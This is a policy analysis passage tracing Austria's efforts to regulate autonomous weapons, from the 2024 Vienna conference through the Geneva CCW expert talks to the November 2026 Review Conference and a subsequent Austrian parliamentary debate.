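The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France spoke on the second day. More nuclear powers attended than in 2014. India and Israel are not on the list of delegations that spoke.

According to *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* (Klare, 2024), the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan and Turkey said that the CCW remained the most appropriate forum. The United States took the same position in its written submission to the Secretary-General, where it called the expert group "the best opportunity to advance international efforts". Klare does not place Russia, China or France in either camp. Russia had said in the First Committee six months earlier that it preferred Geneva and opposed any treaty.

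Klare writes that most of the states represented supported treaty negotiations, and he names Belgium, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, among others. He also writes that most participants appeared to favour "abandoning the CCW". That is probably an overstatement, because a government could want a treaty and still want to negotiate it through the CCW in Geneva. Bulgaria, which spoke in Vienna, told the Secretary-General a few weeks later that it was ready to negotiate a new CCW protocol.

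### The chair's summary

Schallenberg chaired the conference, and Kmentt read out the chair's summary at the close. Austria had planned from the start not to negotiate an outcome document, and the text is "exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary", without prejudice to anyone's position. The UN General Assembly printed it with the Secretary-General's report.

The summary first warns that fast weapons may leave no time for meaningful human control, that armed groups may acquire them, and that an arms race "looms". It then reports a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable" and regulate the rest.

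Klare found near-universal agreement in Vienna that using autonomous weapons without persistent human control is unlawful and immoral, but the organisers told him the conference had reached no conclusion on how to regulate them. Canada wrote in May that it was unclear which gaps in existing law a new treaty would fill. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Kmentt himself described support for the two-tier approach as growing, "albeit no consensus yet". The summary does not define "ethically unacceptable", and the words go beyond the version of that approach under discussion in Geneva, which would ban only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

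Sixteen points from the panels follow. The most useful ones form an argument about control:

1. The law addresses people, so accountability cannot pass to a machine.
2. To judge whether an attack is lawful, a person must understand the weapon, the place where it will operate and the likely result.
3. A weapon that nobody can adequately understand, or confine to a specific context, is therefore beyond human control and incompatible with lawful use.

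By this reasoning, the same weapon can be acceptable in one place and not in another. A commander might lawfully send a Harpy for an hour over a stretch of desert where the only radars are military. Sending it over a large coastal area with civilian radars would be much harder to justify, because the commander could not foresee what it would hit. Austria's submission lists limits of this kind, covering how long a weapon operates, over what area, how often it may strike and what types of target it may attack.

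The summary also warns that biased data could lead to errors against already marginalised groups, and that conflicts could escalate when machines react to machines. It mentions the Martens clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people in war by "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Austria uses the clause to argue that moral objections can shape the law.

The summary is more cautious than the speeches about weapons that target people. It describes this as "a most pressing ethical issue" but does not call for a ban, although Spoljaric had called for one. Austria went further in its submission, asking for a ban on systems that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity. The softer wording probably made the summary easier for other governments to support.

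The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" appears again near the end. In *At the Crossroads*, Kmentt explained the comparison to Weiss: after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scientists including Oppenheimer and Einstein warned of the consequences and pressed for regulation, as AI experts do now, and geopolitics again makes agreement difficult. Kmentt acknowledges that governments ignored the scientists, which makes the comparison a precedent for failure. The comparison may also be misleading. At Austria's 2021 conference, Nakamitsu had warned against thinking of an AI arms race in Cold War terms, because private companies develop the underlying technology and many others can obtain it.

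Austria ended by affirming "our strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument to regulate autonomous weapons systems". It also repeated the call by Guterres and Spoljaric to conclude negotiations by 2026, and promised to send the summary to the Secretary-General. The statement committed Austria and, at most, the states that later chose to join it, although Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed it to "the group".

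### Endorsements without a separate pledge

Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary, and 20, including Austria, had done so when the UN published it in July 2024. Three were NATO members (Albania, Belgium and Hungary). Of the five regional hosts, only Costa Rica was on the list. New Zealand also endorsed the summary, according to de Schot's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. By early 2025, Kmentt put the total at 40.

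That is a modest number compared with the 86 supporters the Humanitarian Pledge had about five months after the 2014 conference, and far below the majorities Austria's resolutions have won in the General Assembly. The form of the text may partly explain the difference. The pledge was a short promise, and vague about what would follow. The 2024 summary made sixteen points on law, ethics and security, and a government that objected to any one of them had a reason not to endorse it.

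Austria also followed its 2014 conference on nuclear weapons by meeting at the Hofburg, inviting all states and campaigners, holding a forum beforehand, and issuing a text on its own authority as host. Unlike in 2014, it did not issue a second text making a national pledge and inviting others to join it. The programme also had no session for survivors, who had been central to the 2014 conference.

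Kmentt seems to have thought that the method used for nuclear weapons could not simply be repeated. "A classical approach to arms control doesn't work", he told Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine*, because the subject is a combination of civilian and military technologies, not a single weapon. Tirone took him to imply that countries might have to make do with export controls and existing humanitarian law. That reading is hard to reconcile with Kmentt's remark to Weiss that the challenge was now to move from discussion to negotiating a treaty. Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36 and one of the panellists, said, "We are not at the stage of drafting treaty text yet".

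States were able to sign a pledge later in 2024, at an international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The pledge, RCRC Conference's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, repeats the summary's commitment almost word for word and opens it to national Red Cross societies as well as states. Its call for signatories to work "in all relevant fora" leaves open which forum should produce a treaty.

### Whether Vienna undercut Geneva

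Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at VCDNP, criticised the conference in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises his argument that Austria had organised the conference to push states to break with the Geneva talks, which were too slow for supporters of a strict treaty. He warned that if those supporters went ahead without the hesitant states, they could fatally damage the talks and produce a treaty with little practical effect. Preventing harm from autonomous weapons, he wrote, "means engaging productively with states that are willing to inflict this harm".

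He proposed a lenient binding instrument alongside stricter voluntary measures, and advised the treaty's supporters to stay in the existing talks and win others over. He admitted that even this might fail. Austria and its partners had made nearly the opposite choice on landmines, preferring a strong ban with fewer members.

Austria said the conference supported the Geneva talks. Its submission stated that Vienna "built upon the valuable work already conducted in the UN fora" and credited the expert group with fostering agreement on the two-tier approach. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, spoke in Vienna and plainly did not regard the conference as a threat. In his statement, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he hoped the attention would "energize our discussion". He also reminded his audience that "the important actors" were active participants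 in Geneva, a friendlier version of Hoppenbrouwers's point.

Hoppenbrouwers had grounds for pointing to a tension, however. Austria prominently featured two speakers who said the CCW could not produce results. Article 36 welcomed the conference as a chance to advance the debate outside a deadlocked CCW. Bilgeri wrote afterwards that a few reluctant governments "should not stop the rest of us from moving forward". Austria most likely wanted the Geneva talks to succeed, but also wanted the states blocking them to see that others might pursue rules in another forum.

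In a 2025 article, Kmentt wrote that the immediate priority was for the expert group to finish its work successfully, with a recommendation to open treaty negotiations. But he rejected the view that rules are worthless unless every major military power accepts them. He doubted that weapons beyond human control offer any military advantage, so he thought a state would lose little by giving them up. He also argued that a government that waits for everyone to agree is accepting weapons it believes are unlawful, for itself or for its adversaries.

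The first argument is hard to reconcile with his own observation that militaries want these weapons for their speed, which often comes at the expense of human control. If he is right about that, militaries that keep human control would give up an advantage, at least in some kinds of fighting. The second argument is better as a reply to calls for delay than as a defence of a treaty without the main producers. Existing law already forbids unlawful attacks, and a state can insist on that while it waits, but without new rules it cannot easily say what the law permits for a particular system.

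The Geneva talks did not suffer the damage Hoppenbrouwers had feared. The United Nations report on the expert group's 2024 sessions cites the Vienna summary and the Freetown communiqué, and records that a number of delegations called for a new CCW protocol. The group kept meeting until September 2026. Its talks ended with a watered-down report but a record number of states in favour of negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

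## Austria in the Geneva expert talks, from 2013 to November 2026

The Geneva talks that Hoppenbrouwers accused Austria of undermining were already more than ten years old. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts to "discuss the questions" raised by autonomous weapons. Three years of informal meetings followed, and the parties created the expert group in 2016. In 2018, Austria began asking for more than discussion.

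### The 2018 proposal

At the April 2018 session, Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined the governments calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, though China called for a ban only on their use. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted 26 such governments in total. Austria and other states also proposed at the session that the CCW parties agree in November to open treaty negotiations, according to the Campaign's *Report on Activities* (2018).

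Austria, Brazil and Chile then submitted the idea in writing. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their paper as a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument" on the legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns about these weapons. The purpose was to "ensure human control over the critical functions", meaning selecting targets and using force (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2018). Docherty (2018), speaking for Human Rights Watch, supported a mandate for talks to begin in 2019.

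Austria had made a very similar request in November 2006, when it, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked a CCW Review Conference for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch reproduces the 2006 text, which has almost the same title as the 2018 one. The attempt failed, and supporters of a ban concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW in 2008.

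The expert group debated the new proposal in August 2018. *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, the African Group, Austria, Brazil and Mexico wanted a negotiating mandate. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead, and about ten other countries seemed to agree, among them Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. The United States and Russia rejected both ideas. They argued that states should apply existing law and would accept only further discussion.

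The American delegation called the concept of meaningful human control "divisive" and preferred to speak of human judgement. Its working paper, quoted in Acheson's *Effectuating our intention* (2018), argued that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders". How much a person needs to do would vary with the weapon and the setting, and engineering, testing and training would make the weapon behave as expected. This is a serious argument, because a soldier who aims an inaccurate weapon by hand may kill more civilians than one who launches an accurate autonomous one. But it relies on tests to predict what a weapon will do in places and against opponents that the testers did not foresee.

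Austria's ambassador, Thomas Hajnoczi, told the expert group in Geneva that "human control is not an alternative," according to Reaching Critical Will. He said it was necessary for anyone who wanted to stay within established law and ethics.

Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba at first refused to simply extend the expert group's old mandate. The group talked for eight extra hours, until 1:10 on Saturday morning, and then extended the mandate anyway, ICT4Peace (2018) reported. In November 2018, the CCW parties gave the group seven days of meetings for 2019 instead of ten, at Russia's insistence, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

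### What consensus allowed up to 2023

The main result agreed in these years was a list of guiding principles, which grew from ten in 2018 to eleven when the CCW parties endorsed it in 2019. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. Almost every government could accept them because they left open what a commander must know or do before launching such a weapon.

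In 2021 the group had a mandate to recommend more. SIPRI found that delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft report, and that the Belgian chair had to reissue it as a summary on his own responsibility. Cuba had sided with Austria in 2018, so the objections did not come only from governments that opposed strong rules.

In their *Working paper* (2022), Austria, Argentina and 21 other states expressed "deep disappointment" and warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced a "substantive outcome commensurate with the urgency of the issue". They wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and to limit the others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. They said voluntary measures could complement such rules but not replace them.

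The same states wrote that weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law "are de facto already prohibited". This concession exposes a weakness in the two-tier approach, because an opponent can reasonably ask why states need a treaty if its first tier bans only what is already unlawful.

Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) is a better answer, because in it Austria tried to specify what lawful use requires. Anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous weapon would have to meet three conditions:

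1. **Understand the weapon.** The person must know what will trigger an attack, including an unintended one, and must be able to trace the outcome back to a human decision.
2. **Assess the setting.** The person must judge what could trigger an attack in that particular environment, over the time the weapon will operate.
3. **Limit the weapon.** The person must restrict its duration, area and number of attacks enough to judge the likely results, and must be able to adjust, interrupt or deactivate it if it would otherwise leave the setting they assessed.

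Austria wanted to ban any system that cannot meet all three conditions. It wanted a separate ban on systems that select and attack people in a way that violates human dignity, even if they meet the conditions.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in practice. Armed forces want autonomy partly because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and without that link the operator cannot call the drone back. A timer or a fixed boundary might satisfy the condition, but Austria did not say whether it would. The ban on attacking people is even harder to apply because Austria did not explain which attacks by an autonomous weapon would violate dignity.

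Austria also wants to drop the word "lethal" from the UN's name for these weapons. In 2024 it pointed out to the Secretary-General that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, so the rules should also cover weapons that only wound.

By March 2023 some campaigners had concluded that the Geneva talks were mainly useful as preparation. In *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) praised the substance of the discussion but expected states to use it in another forum.

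### The 2023 mandate and the rolling text

Under the mandate of November 2023, the group had to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording allowed supporters of a treaty to begin drafting its contents, while opponents could still insist that the result be a declaration or guidelines.

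The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined proposals from all sides into a single rolling text in 2024 and revised it from session to session. He presented it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to the United Nations report on that year's sessions. This encouraged governments to discuss wording without committing themselves, but it also let any of them reopen a widely supported provision at the end.

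The text began with a definition, which in the July 2024 draft excluded remote-controlled munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. Article 36 accepted these exclusions in its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) but noted that mines fit the definition. The draft also referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", a looser phrase than the meaningful human control that Austria wanted. The main provisions followed the two-tier approach.

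In April 2026 Kmentt said the text translated humanitarian law, which was "written for humans", into the realities of autonomous warfare. He said it safeguarded accountability and linked the effects of force to human agency. Austria had also praised the text's substance at the New York consultations, but insisted that only a binding instrument would be enough (Austria 2025). The text was narrower than Austria's 2023 paper, so Austria evidently saw it as a compromise, but one worth turning into a treaty.

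In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW parties, including Austria, and three observers. Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland also joined, although all nine had favoured a political declaration in 2018. Their change of position is probably the best evidence that the slow Geneva process persuaded governments. Austria could not have changed their positions by outvoting them.

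Four more states joined in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots. By September 2026, negotiations had the support of 76 states, including a majority of CCW parties (70 of 128).

### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to in den Bosch's statement to the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference (United Nations transcript, 2026). Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. A person familiar with the talks told the *Washington Post* that it was "death by a thousand paper cuts".

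The report kept a definition of the weapons and some restrictions on them. According to Human Rights Watch, it also affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. That wording seems better than the July 2024 draft's "involvement and judgement". The United States had resisted references to human control since 2018, so the treaty's supporters won at least one argument in a session that went badly for them.

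### Austria's proposal for 2027

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol. Under their proposal, the expert group would meet for 25 days in three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to the CCW parties' annual meeting later that year. The seven countries wanted negotiators to build on the elements the group had agreed in September. They did not propose specific prohibitions, which avoided another argument about substance before the talks opened.

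The Convention offers another way to start negotiations. If a state proposes a protocol under Article 8 and a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explained that August. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 already supported negotiations. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the Convention itself, which they adopted by consensus. A majority could therefore convene the conference but might not be able to adopt a protocol.

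### The Review Conference

The seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over the rights of observers. On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced one decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. About a dozen states backed the one-year deadline that Austria's group wanted. By mid-week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. Løvold, who followed the talks in Geneva and plainly sides with the majority, describes how the proposal then changed:

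| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
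| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol binds the states that join it, but an instrument may be a declaration or a set of guidelines. The majority had given up the protocol before 2:00, and with it the guarantee of a binding result. Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were removed. The final text leaves open whether the parties will adopt the result as a binding protocol.

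The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Russia has argued since 2018 that existing law is sufficient, and it sees advantages in autonomy. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, a newsletter on UN diplomacy. The proposal fits the earlier US position that states should clarify how existing law applies before they consider new law.

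Supporters of a treaty answered that the law was written for people, and that applying it to software without clear rules leaves too much to each army's interpretation. They could also cite an August report in the *New York Times* on civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine. Austria did not have this kind of evidence when it took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023.

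The expert group now has two years, with sessions in March and in August–September 2027. The majority gained a mandate that covers the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. Opponents also gave way on the timetable, which is much closer to the two years the majority wanted than to the five the United States wanted, but they kept control over the instrument's legal form.

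### Whether to leave the CCW

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that diplomats had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the result raised doubts about whether the negotiating framework was viable. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to act outside the CCW.

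Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, maintained that a binding result was still possible within the CCW. The mandate allows one, and the CCW parties have adopted binding protocols by consensus before, most recently on explosive remnants of war in 2003. But every draft until 2028 will also need consensus, and neither Russia nor the United States has indicated that it will accept a protocol.

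The critics give the better account of what is likely to happen in Geneva, but they are less convincing about what would happen elsewhere. The 42 states said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", and some of them, including France and Germany, may have signed partly because the major military powers would be taking part. Both countries stayed away from the nuclear ban talks in 2017. A treaty conference outside the CCW could probably still attract many states, as the cluster munitions talks did, but nobody can tell from the list of 98 which states would join.

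### The debate in Vienna

Ahead of the Review Conference, Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger, Schallenberg's successor, had warned of "Terminator" killer robots in her speech to the General Assembly on 24 September, according to krone.at's *Meinl-Reisinger warnt vor Terminator-Killerroboter* (2026).

On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva decision, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament voted unanimously for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons that select targets and use force without human control. The three governing parties, the conservative ÖVP, the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS, had tabled the motion. They also asked the government to work for international rules on all other autonomous weapons and for a common EU position, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus*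 (2026). The motion restates the two-tier approach and does not call on the government to leave the CCW.

The Greens wanted Austria to act at home as well, and their own motion called for a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and choose and attack human targets by themselves. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP said the parties agreed on practically all the core demands, but that the coalition had concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria needed such a law to argue its position credibly abroad. In his view, the resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry. The far-right FPÖ was willing to support both motions, but even with its votes the Greens could not outvote the coalition.

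Stögmüller had a point. Austria has argued that a state loses little by giving up weapons beyond human control, and a national ban would test that claim with little risk, because the proposed law would apply only to unpredictable systems that attack people and so would hardly affect air defences that shoot down missiles. The coalition's worry about acting alone is also odd, because Austria made a national pledge on nuclear weapons in 2014 and invited others to follow.

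Meinl-Reisinger told the committee that she already regarded the subject as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy, and that AI in weapons raised the question of who is ultimately responsible for military operations. An FPÖ member, Reifberger, wanted a ban on autonomous weapons to be one of a few core themes that Austria would concentrate on in the UN Security Council. He spoke as though Austria would have a seat there. Kmentt had said in April, when Austria was still a candidate, that its disarmament work would shape what it did on the Council if elected. A seat would give Austria a prominent place to raise the subject, though Russia and the United States have vetoes there too.
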